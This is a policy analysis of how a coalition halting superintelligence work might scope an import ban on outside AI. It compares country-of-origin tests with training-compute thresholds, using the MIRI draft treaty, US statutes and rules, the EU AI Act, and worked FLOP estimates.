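# Scoping a ban on foreign AI: country of origin, training compute, capability or developer conduct

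## What a coalition ban on outside AI is for, and what its scope decides

A coalition ban on outside AI is a proposed trade measure. A group of states agrees to stop work that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and closes its market to AI from states that have not agreed to stop. No government has adopted such a ban. A few plans for an international halt include one, alongside many other measures on computer chips, inspections and sanctions.

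The agreement behind the ban is a halt regime, which stops training and research towards superintelligence but allows present, safe uses of AI. An outside developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI and is based in a non-member state, meaning one that has not joined the agreement. People in member states would still use chatbots, translators and coding tools, and outside developers would want to sell to them. The scope of the ban determines which of those developers' products member states turn away.

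### Two plans that include a ban

One of the plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition. Members would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some kinds of AI research. The team is concerned about outsiders because leads in AI are short. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next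 closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The draft's clauses on non-member states mostly restrict what flows out to them. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, members refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-member states. According to the drafters' notes, members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet or using members' AI models. Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, members should normally try steps such as trade restrictions before cyber operations or military force. MIRI's *Summary* explains that Article I does not oblige members to enforce the prohibition on outsiders, only to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.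 Unless members restrict trade under Article XII, these clauses leave an outside company free to sell its chatbot in member states.

In a later post about states that stay outside, MIRI recommends "import bans on AI services developed in non-party countries" as a straightforward way to make staying outside costly. Unlike the test in Article XII, this one would shut a country's firms out of the market because their government had not joined, whatever the firms themselves were doing.

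The other plan, also from late 2025, starts without the superpowers and is addressed to middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at its creation, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. Members of the middle-powers agreement would use that leverage by imposing export controls on AI-relevant hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from non-members. They would impose heavier penalties, from targeted sanctions up to full economic isolation, as an outside actor crossed agreed red lines in its research. Import restrictions would therefore depend on membership, while harsher measures would depend on conduct. For the halt itself, the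 plan refers to a verification framework such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft.

The middle-powers agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Its drafters chose thresholds they considered high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without a superpower's sponsorship. A fifth of the world's population is roughly 1.6 billion people, so a group of rich democracies could not meet the condition without populous partners. When the agreement took effect, up to four fifths of world output could still be outside it.

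The effect of a ban on outside AI depends on which countries found the coalition. If the United States and China are members, most frontier developers are inside, and the ban excludes only a few minor ones. If both are outside, the ban excludes nearly all of the leading products, and the members' own citizens and firms bear much of the burden. *The Closing Window* (2026) favors starting with the superpowers. It argues that a restraint regime could plausibly grow from an American-Chinese agreement, with each power bringing in its allies, but that this becomes harder if AI development spreads to more countries or if fewer states align with either power. For a coalition of middle powers, the survey of twenty jurisdictions reports a relevant objection by Leicht, who holds that using middle-power regulation to constrain frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive.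 He is criticizing domestic regulation, and a joint refusal to buy by a fifth of the world economy is a blunter measure, but his doubt about how much influence these markets have applies to both.

Some plans to restrain AI rely on incentives instead. In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China place nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can audit, jointly raise a ceiling on capability, and pause at about the level of top human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, other countries would later join as observers with almost no vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The blogger calls this a nice gesture more than a necessity, because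 no other country could do much with AI on its own. If he is right, an import ban in such a world would exclude almost nobody.

### Three purposes

A government could want a ban on outside AI for three separate reasons, all of which appear in MIRI's post. The post does not address whether one rule can serve all three.

The most obvious purpose of a ban is safety at home. MIRI warns that a developer in a non-member state may build a model more capable than anything available inside the coalition, so that merely running it becomes more dangerous. The draft treaty does little to address this danger, because Scher and colleagues concentrate on training and mostly leave the running of existing models alone. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance work on superintelligence by much. They also think inspectors can tell far more easily that someone is training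 a new model than that someone is using an old one for forbidden research. The first reason might not hold for a much stronger model from outside, which a laboratory in a member state could use for forbidden research in a data centre that had passed inspection. A member-state firm could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to get much of its ability with less computation. The firm could then stay under the training limits and still come close to the outside model.

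Protecting people at home calls for a narrow rule that ignores the developer's nationality. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is as dangerous from a friendly state as from a hostile one, and a small translation model is harmless whoever made it. But if an outside developer built a superintelligence that nobody could control, refusing to buy it would protect no one. MIRI similarly warns that a single reckless project outside the coalition would nullify the restraint of every member. An import ban can keep out moderately dangerous systems, but it can reduce the danger that motivates the halt only by changing what outside developers do.

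Competition gives a government another reason to ban outside AI. Firms in member states would bear the costs of monitoring, inspections and lost opportunities. MIRI argues that less careful firms elsewhere could undercut them, and that the disadvantaged firms would then lobby their governments against joining. On this view the ban protects political support for the halt, so the test should be whether a seller carries the same burdens as its rivals in member states. A company in a non-member state that has accepted the same limits and inspectors has no unfair advantage, so there is no reason to exclude it. The case for excluding cheap small products is stronger when the seller is still racing to build frontier AI, at least where frontier profits or distillation from its frontier model make them cheap.

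It is less clear than the post suggests how much protection member-state firms would need. MIRI also argues in the post that states without large stocks of advanced chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. If the chip controls work that well, outsiders could undercut member-state firms mainly in the early years, before the outsiders' chips wear out or become obsolete. The problem would last much longer if a state with many chips stayed outside the coalition. The middle-powers agreement would begin in that situation, although its members have no frontier developers and so would have fewer firms at the top of the market to protect.

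The remaining purpose is leverage over states outside the coalition. MIRI wants staying outside to be economically costly. In the middle-powers proposal, each new member is meant to make membership more attractive and isolation more expensive, until the superpowers themselves give way. A broad ban gives more leverage, because the more sales a state's firms lose, the more reason its government has to join. Banning a harmless photo app therefore adds as much pressure as banning a chatbot with the same revenue. But the designers must also decide whether they are trying to influence governments or companies. If they want governments to join, exempting well-behaved companies weakens the ban, because an exempt company has less reason to press its government. If they mainly want dangerous training to stop, the exemption is the most useful part of the rule, because a company can act on it even when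 its government refuses to join.

Either way, a state whose firms export little AI loses little from the ban. The coalition has far more leverage over such a state through its chips than through its customers, and MIRI's main inducement is access to the members' computing clusters for socially beneficial uses.

### The parts of a scope rule

A ban's scope rule sets which AI the ban covers, from whom and in which uses. The drafter has to choose whom the rule covers, which artefact and act it applies to, and which exemptions it allows.

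A ban can define its targets by producer or by product. A producer-based rule depends on the developer's country or conduct. A product-based rule depends on the model being sold, and can use either training compute or a capability threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability threshold is a level of measured performance, in general or on dangerous tasks, above which the ban applies. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, and chose compute only because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before its developer has trained it. An import ban covers models that already exist, which officials can test, so this reason for using compute is weaker for an import ban than for a limit on training.

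A country test has to specify which place counts. MIRI's phrase, services "developed in" non-member states, refers to where the work happened. The middle-powers agreement restricts services "from" non-members, which could mean where the seller is based. The two places differ when a company in a member state moves its research to an unmonitored laboratory outside the coalition but still sells the model from inside. MIRI lists moving research this way among the threats to the treaty.

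A ban's scope also depends on which kinds of AI product it covers. A hosted service runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and adapt. Many ordinary products, from cameras to accounting software, also contain a model. Both plans use the term AI "services", which plainly covers hosted chatbots but leaves room for dispute over downloads and embedded models. In their rules for members, Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, and settle for limiting how much further training anyone may do on them.

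Embedded models raise the question of what counts as AI. The draft treaty's definition covers any computer system that does work requiring thought, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical world, in society or on computer networks. Its drafters admit that this is possibly too broad and that it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. The breadth does little harm in a treaty that restricts large training runs, because no spellchecker comes near the limit. But the scope of a ban on all AI from non-member states would depend mostly on the definition, and the ban might cover every imported word processor. The drafters also fear that if the treaty covered only today's machine learning, researchers would look for methods just outside the wording.

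The act that is banned determines who must obey. A ban on sale binds the outside vendor and its resellers. A ban on hosting binds cloud companies in member states, which may run an outsider's open weights without a contract with the outsider. A ban on use binds everyone, including a student running a downloaded model on a laptop. Under the MIRI draft, members and their nationals already may not fund, host or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. Read literally, "fund" might cover a subscription paid to a developer that is still racing, though MIRI's account of the duty does not go that far.

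Exemptions can change what a ban is based on. Article IV lets the treaty's technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, and an import ban could use the same list. The ban could also exempt any developer under a verified halt obligation, which is a binding duty not to train or research beyond the regime's limits, checked by inspectors or monitoring systems. That exemption would, in practice, turn a country-of-origin ban into one based on developer conduct.

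### Five test cases

Five imagined products show where the candidate rules diverge.

- Case A is a frontier chatbot from an outside developer that has not halted. Its training took about 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in the MIRI draft. Safety, competition and leverage all argue for excluding it, so a rule that lets it in has failed.
- Case B is a small translation model from the same developer, with about 10^22 FLOP of training. Scher and colleagues reckon that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a cluster worth about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computation in roughly a week, and their draft lets firms in member states train models up to that size without asking anyone. The model endangers nobody. Its revenue, however, goes to a company that is still racing.
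- Case C is a photo-editing app from a company in a non-member state. The company trains no AI itself. It bought a small model from a supplier and built it into the app, and it may not know how the supplier trained the model. The supplier could even be a firm in a member state.
- Case D is an open-weight model with about 4×10^24 FLOP of training, released by a developer in a non-member state, which a firm in a member state has adapted and now hosts for its own customers. The size is the one that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The adapted version is a derivative model, meaning one that somebody made by adapting, merging or distilling another. No outside seller takes part, and a ban would land on the member-state firm. That firm could also point out that its domestic rivals may still run their own models of the same size or larger, provided they trained them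 before the halt.
- Case E is the services of an outside developer that has stopped frontier training and admitted inspectors, although its government has not joined. There is a partial precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts international inspection of its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. A country test excludes this developer and a conduct test admits it. Under a compute or capability test the answer depends on which model the company is selling, and that could be an old one as large as the chatbot in case A.

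## Barring all AI from non-member states

The broadest rule would bar all AI from every non-member state, regardless of what the product does or how its developer behaves. MIRI comes closest to proposing one, in the post that recommends import bans and foresees "blacklisting of AI services developed in those countries". The post sets no minimum size or capability and exempts no individual firm, but it covers the ban in only a couple of sentences, so the lack of exemptions may be unintentional.

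The practical case for such a blunt rule is that officials would have little to find out, since treaty membership is public. A compute threshold requires someone to establish how much computation went into each model, and a capability threshold requires someone to test each model, perhaps again after every update. A country rule needs neither step, and developers cannot get around it by understating the size of a training run or by training a model to do badly on the test.

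The rule also spreads the losses from staying outside the agreement across a country's whole software industry. MIRI expects AI companies in non-member states to lobby against joining, because they would profit from getting close to superintelligence without paying for the damage if it went wrong. A ban on frontier models alone would hurt mainly those companies, which are the least likely to argue for a halt. A ban that also covered translation software and accounting packages would hurt companies that have no stake in frontier research and good reason to want their government to join. The economist William Nordhaus accepted a similar loss of precision in his proposal for climate clubs, whose members would charge a uniform tariff on goods from non-members. MIRI's own precedent is the sanctions that most of the world imposed on North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,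 which extended well beyond the weapons programme.

### Deciding where an AI product comes from

Officials can easily check whether a state has joined, but determining which state an AI product comes from can be much harder, because they could look at the company's headquarters, its owners, the people who control it, or the places where it trains and runs its models.

A hypothetical company that sells a coding assistant has its head office and legal registration in a member state. An investment fund in a non-member state owns 30% of the shares and appoints two of the five directors. The founders own 10%, and thousands of small investors in member states hold the rest. The company started from an open-weight model that a laboratory in a non-member state had released, trained it further in a rented data centre in that state, and now serves customers from computers in the member state.

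| Test | What officials look at | Result for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Head office and place of registration | Member state, so admitted |
| Ultimate parent | Whether another company owns more than half | No parent, so admitted |
| Ownership share | Whether outsiders own at least 20% | The fund owns 30%, so barred |
| Legal control | Whether outsiders can decide important matters | Open to dispute, since the fund is the largest holder but lacks a majority |
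| Place of training | Where the computation took place | Non-member state, so barred |
| Place of hosting | Where the model runs for customers | Member state, so admitted |
| Base model | Who made the model it started from | Outside laboratory, so barred |

Some of these tests are easy to get around. Under a hosting test, the racing developer in case A could rent servers in a member state and sell its frontier chatbot there. A place-of-training test is little better, because companies can rent computers in other countries, though the US chip-access rule of November 2026 is meant to limit this for American chips. A company can also move its registered office without moving its laboratory. Tests of ownership and control are harder to get around, but they require officials to investigate shareholders and contracts, which weakens the claim that a country rule is simple.

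Real companies raise the same difficulty. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Apex Enterprise Solutions on its Entity List, which restricts a company's purchases of AI chips and other advanced American technology. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, Apex is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes it Singaporean by headquarters and Chinese by ultimate parent. The department listed six other firms with it, including MSFusion of Malaysia. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reported that, a week before the listing, MSFusion had said that it had no equity link with Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the case, and that no outsider controlled it. An import ban based on ownership would produce the same arguments.

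For AI, the origin of the base model may matter most. The National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and that Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, moved to a Qwen base. It also reports that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, are based on Qwen. South Korea has reportedly already applied a strict origin test, dropping Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent. If a coalition without China did the same, it might have to bar the national models of its own members.

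American export law contains an even wider test. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the weights of an advanced model could fall under American control if the developer trained the model in a facility built around American chips, in any country. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remains in the regulations. A coalition that used this test would treat a large share of the world's models as American.

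### Definitions in existing law

Three American texts show how lawmakers have chosen among these tests. The lawmakers were worried about spying, sabotage and dependence on rivals, and were not considering a halt.

Congress enacted section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and forbids contractors to use it in their defence work. The term covers any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least 20%. The prohibition also applies to "successor" AI from these developers.

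The section automatically bans AI from only one named corporate family and is much weaker for other Chinese companies. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence from one of them, or appears on either of two government lists. But the Secretary is required only to consider issuing guidance against such companies, and the guidance would reach only AI that the Secretary judged a risk to national security. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, treats all of these companies as part of one definition of covered AI, which makes the automatic ban look broader than it is.

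One of the two lists is the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. Alibaba challenged its listing in June 2026, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked certain restrictions, according to Global Times. A rule based on treaty membership would avoid that kind of lawsuit, at least for companies that plainly belong to a non-member state, because the government would not have to prove anything about the individual firm.

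U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Rick Scott and Gary Peters, would extend origin tests to executive agencies generally. A federal procurement council would list AI produced or developed by a foreign adversary, and agencies would review the listed AI and consider excluding it. The bill defines a "foreign adversary entity" by domicile, headquarters, principal place of business and the law under which a company is organised. The definition also covers any company in which such persons together own at least 20%, and anyone under their direction or control. It does not consider where the company trained or hosts the model.

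The bill's drafting also leaves a gap, because the council's list covers AI from a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as the country itself. The wide definition of an entity applies only to the agencies' review. On a literal reading, the council would list AI made by the Chinese state but might never list a private Chinese company's chatbot. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

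A 20% ownership limit is manageable when it covers four countries whose investors own little of most Western companies. A halt coalition would apply it to every state that had not joined. If the coalition counted combined holdings, as the Senate bill does, it could bar companies in its own member states because pension funds and small investors in non-member states had bought their shares. A middle-power coalition without the United States would have this problem immediately, because American investors hold large stakes in companies across Europe and Asia.

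The third text, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, is already in force and comes closest to barring a class of software by country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it prohibits manufacturers from knowingly importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian software that runs their wireless connections or drives them automatically. The current wording is in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online edition of the regulations.

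Under this rule a company counts as Chinese or Russian if it has its headquarters, registration or principal place of business in one of those countries. It also counts if people or companies there have the power to decide important matters for it, "whether or not exercised". That power can come from a majority of votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, a special share, contracts or informal arrangements. The rule sets no fixed percentage, so the fund's stake in the imagined company might or might not bring it under the ban. A manufacturer under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if an American company wrote the software.

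On its own, the definition would also cover every Chinese or Russian citizen who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, wherever they work. The Bureau therefore added that software does not become Chinese or Russian solely because of its programmers' citizenship. A halt coalition would need the same exception, because laboratories in member states employ researchers from non-member states.

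The Bureau excluded open-source software from the ban, defining it as software whose human-readable source code is available in its entirety for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. The exclusion ends if a company modifies the code for proprietary purposes and does not share the result. Open-weight models fit this definition poorly because their weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as source code, and developers often withhold the training data and training code. If a coalition copied the exclusion word for word, most open-weight models would probably still be banned.

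The Bureau also excluded software components that date from before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. A coalition could borrow this exclusion more easily, by setting a similar cut-off date for AI in products that people already own.

The rule requires sellers to do the initial work of proving origin by investigating their suppliers and certifying the result at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. This is feasible partly because the rule covers only two systems in light road vehicles. A ban on all AI would require almost everyone who sells software to do the same.

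### The American debate on a general ban

American officials have argued since 2025 about whether to go further and restrict Chinese models across the economy. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios, the Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese open-source models. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation initially blocked them. Supporters of restrictions regained influence in 2026, after White House staff changes and the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Options under discussion included sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models.

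Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the administration would rely on vaguer pressure. He said officials need only create enough legal risk to make every regulated business back away. He warned that if large cloud companies were scared out of offering Chinese models, start-ups would turn to less reputable providers. The Decoder adds that a ban would do little to reduce the security risks of open models, and that defenders use these models too.

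Relations with Beijing also held the administration back. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction. The listings would have restricted what the firms could buy from America, but Americans could still have used their models. The October 2026 federal order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies applied only to that company, yet China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

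By November the administration was considering a disclosure requirement instead. Reuters reported that officials had discussed making companies publish which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times). They hoped to discourage the practice without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, replied that it relies mostly on American models, and that the few Chinese ones it uses are all open-source and run only through approved providers in the United States.

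Congress has also stopped short of a general ban. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on 20 November that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance customers want.

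The two chairmen compared the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. Even so, the committees asked for prohibitions only in federal systems and contract work, and for the removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. At the end of November 2026, the United States still had no general ban.

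A halt coalition would face some of these obstacles too. Its firms would also be using cheap outside models, often on computers in member states, and would have to pay to replace them. Friction with the outside government would matter less, since the ban is partly meant to put pressure on that government. Members who believed that outside training threatened everyone's survival might also accept burdens that American officials would not accept over spying and dependence. The American record shows how hard it is to adopt a country-wide ban for ordinary security reasons, but it is weaker evidence about a coalition acting on a much greater fear.

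### Whether origin matters to safety

Critics of an origin rule can point out that a model's capabilities cannot be inferred from its developer's country. The rule bars a harmless photo app and a dangerous research assistant alike. It also treats a company that has stopped frontier training and admitted inspectors the same as a rival that continues training, so the company gains no sales by stopping. Beijing's complaint about discrimination has a counterpart in trade law, which limits how far states may treat similar products differently because of their origin.

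Defenders reply that governments will apply a simple rule, while an elaborate one may go unenforced because every exemption gives companies something to lobby for and officials something to investigate. The American texts support this only in part. Congress enacted a simple rule, but it was simple because it named DeepSeek and High Flyer. Where lawmakers used a test that covered every company in a country, they gave the Secretary discretion. The Commerce Department applied a country test to cars, but limited it to two systems and added exceptions for open-source code, older components and employees' citizenship.

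A better defence is that a developer's country of origin determines which government can overrule it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American AI company, an unpublished letter ordering it to suspend foreign access to its two newest models. One of them stayed unavailable abroad for about three weeks, according to the National Law Review. A government that can withdraw a product overnight could perhaps also order a laboratory to resume training, or take over its models. A promise from a company in a non-member state is therefore less secure than the same promise from a company in a member state.

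This argument is strongest for hosted services, because the outside developer can change the model at any time and may have to obey its own government when it does. It is much weaker for open weights that a member-state firm has already downloaded, since no foreign government can alter that copy. It doesn't justify barring the photo app, unless the app sends its revenue to a developer that is racing.

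### The five test cases

The results below are based on a fairly ordinary version of the rule, which bars AI from any company headquartered in a non-member state or controlled by people there.

The rule bars the frontier chatbot in case A, as all three purposes of the ban require. The coalition does not have to measure the chatbot's training compute (5×10^26 FLOP) or test the model. The chatbot would be allowed only if the coalition counted the country where a model is hosted as its country of origin.

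The ban also covers the small translation model in case B, so users in member states lose a safe product and are no better protected. But it cuts the revenue of a developer that is still racing and adds to the pressure on that developer's government. Whether those gains justify the loss depends on how many such products people use and how easily they can replace them.

Case C, the photo-editing app, shows that the drafter must also decide whether to judge origin by the finished product or by the model inside it. If origin is judged by the product, the rule bars the app even when its model came from a firm in a member state, and that firm loses a customer. If it is judged by the model, the rule allows that app but bars an app made in a member state with a model from outside. The vehicle rule uses both tests. It bars foreign software in any manufacturer's cars, and it bars manufacturers under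 Chinese or Russian control whatever software they use. A coalition that followed it would bar the app in every version of the case.

The adapted open-weight model in case D passes, because the firm that hosts it is in a member state and no outsider controls that firm. A rule based on the base model's origin would bar it. Existing American measures tend towards this stricter approach. The DeepSeek order covers tools built on the company's open code, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), and the vehicle rule's exclusion for open-source code does not cover privately modified code. Freshfields considers it unclear how far "successor" AI reaches in section 1532. If the coalition wanted to stop the outside developer from earning money, admitting the model would do little harm, since the member-state firm may pay the developer nothing. If it wanted to keep strong models out of its territory,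 the rule would fail in case D.

Case E, the developer that has halted and admitted inspectors, stays barred because its government has not joined. The American texts offer different exceptions, few of which would help it. Under the Senate bill, a company leaves the list only by showing that its AI does not come from an adversary, so good conduct does not help. The waivers in section 1532 depend on the buyer's needs, such as research or a critical mission. The vehicle rule comes closer to helping, because officials may authorise an individual transaction after considering how well the applicant can limit Chinese or Russian government influence over the product. A coalition could write a similar licence for developers under inspection, but it would then have to examine their conduct after all.

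Taiwan would make that licence hard to refuse. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and if that kept it out of a halt agreement, a strict membership rule would bar its software. Yet MIRI counts Taiwan among the key participants, because nearly all advanced AI processors come from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

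## Barring models above a training-compute threshold

Under a compute rule, officials would bar any model whose training compute exceeded a set threshold and admit all others, regardless of country of origin. An import ban could use the limit in the MIRI draft, which caps members' new models at 10^24 FLOP.

### The case for a compute line

A developer fixes a model's training compute before it can sell the model. Moving the head office or servers afterwards doesn't change that total, so a compute threshold gives a single result even for a company that seven origin tests classify differently. Developers also tend to know the figure early. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, companies are expected to know before they finish training that they will cross the Act's threshold, because a large run takes considerable planning.

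A compute threshold also exempts most software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this a main argument for such thresholds, noting that developers below the line carry none of the regulatory burden and that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, once or twice a year.

Testers of a finished model find only the dangers they think to look for, a weakness that counting training operations avoids. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends using compute partly for this reason. It concedes that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but every frontier model needs a great deal of it and regulators can count it objectively.

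The coalition could also apply the same compute threshold to training at home and to models from outside. An outside developer would then lose its customers in member states only for training that developers there are also forbidden to do, which answers much of the complaint about discrimination. But the limit in the MIRI draft applies to new training, and members may keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. To match the domestic rule, the border rule would bar an outside model above the threshold only if its developer trained it after the agreement took effect.

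### Counting the operations

The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Scher and colleagues put an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At 50% utilisation, and with 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the total is:

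1,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.8×10^24 FLOP

That is nearly four times the MIRI ban's threshold, but 38% of the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and 4% of the 10^26 threshold in American state law. The same cluster would pass 10^24 on its 24th day, but would need almost eight months to reach 10^25 and more than six years to reach 10^26.

Two of the inputs, number format and utilisation, are open to dispute. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would raise the total to 7.7×10^24 for the same 90 days. The MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its figure by using less precise numbers. Utilisation is harder to establish. At 30% instead of 50%, the company's total falls to 2.3×10^24, and an official who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell which figure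 was right.

A second way to estimate training compute is to count operations. Training a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, close to the 3×10^24 that Scher and colleagues give.

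The harder question is which operations belong in the sum. The European Commission (2025) answered it in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. To decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 line, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to its capabilities, including these items:

- Fine-tuning and other training after the main run count.
- If the developer trained on private synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, the compute spent writing it counts. So do the discards: a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100.
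- If the developer merged existing models or started from one, their training compute counts. Merging two models of 6×10^23 FLOP gives a total of at least 1.2×10^24, which is over the MIRI limit although neither parent was.

Developers may leave out publicly available synthetic data, safety testing, and compute that helped only by teaching their staff something.

The MIRI draft instead applies its limits to each training run, which it defines as any process that optimises a model's parameters. That covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that update parameters, but on a literal reading it does not cover the compute a second model uses to write training data. A developer could also give an old model several rounds of further training, each just under the draft's 10^23 limit for such work. This matters less inside the coalition, where every run above 10^22 needs inspectors'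 approval. A customs official sees only the finished model, so a border rule would need the Commission's cumulative count.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

The EU's threshold has the clearest legal text. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks, although it may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison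 of the two texts.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, use the same figure, and a Chinese draft lists it as one criterion among several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements, whose thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27.

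| Training compute | Source | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | The developer must report the run and obtain approval |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, for further training of existing models | Prohibition |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, for new models | Prohibition |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction |
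| 10^26 | California and New York | Published safety information and incident reports |

Existing legal compute thresholds impose duties on developers, and none automatically bars a model from a market. The European Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but not merely because the model is large. A coalition that used the EU or American threshold for an import ban would be banning models at a level set to trigger reporting.

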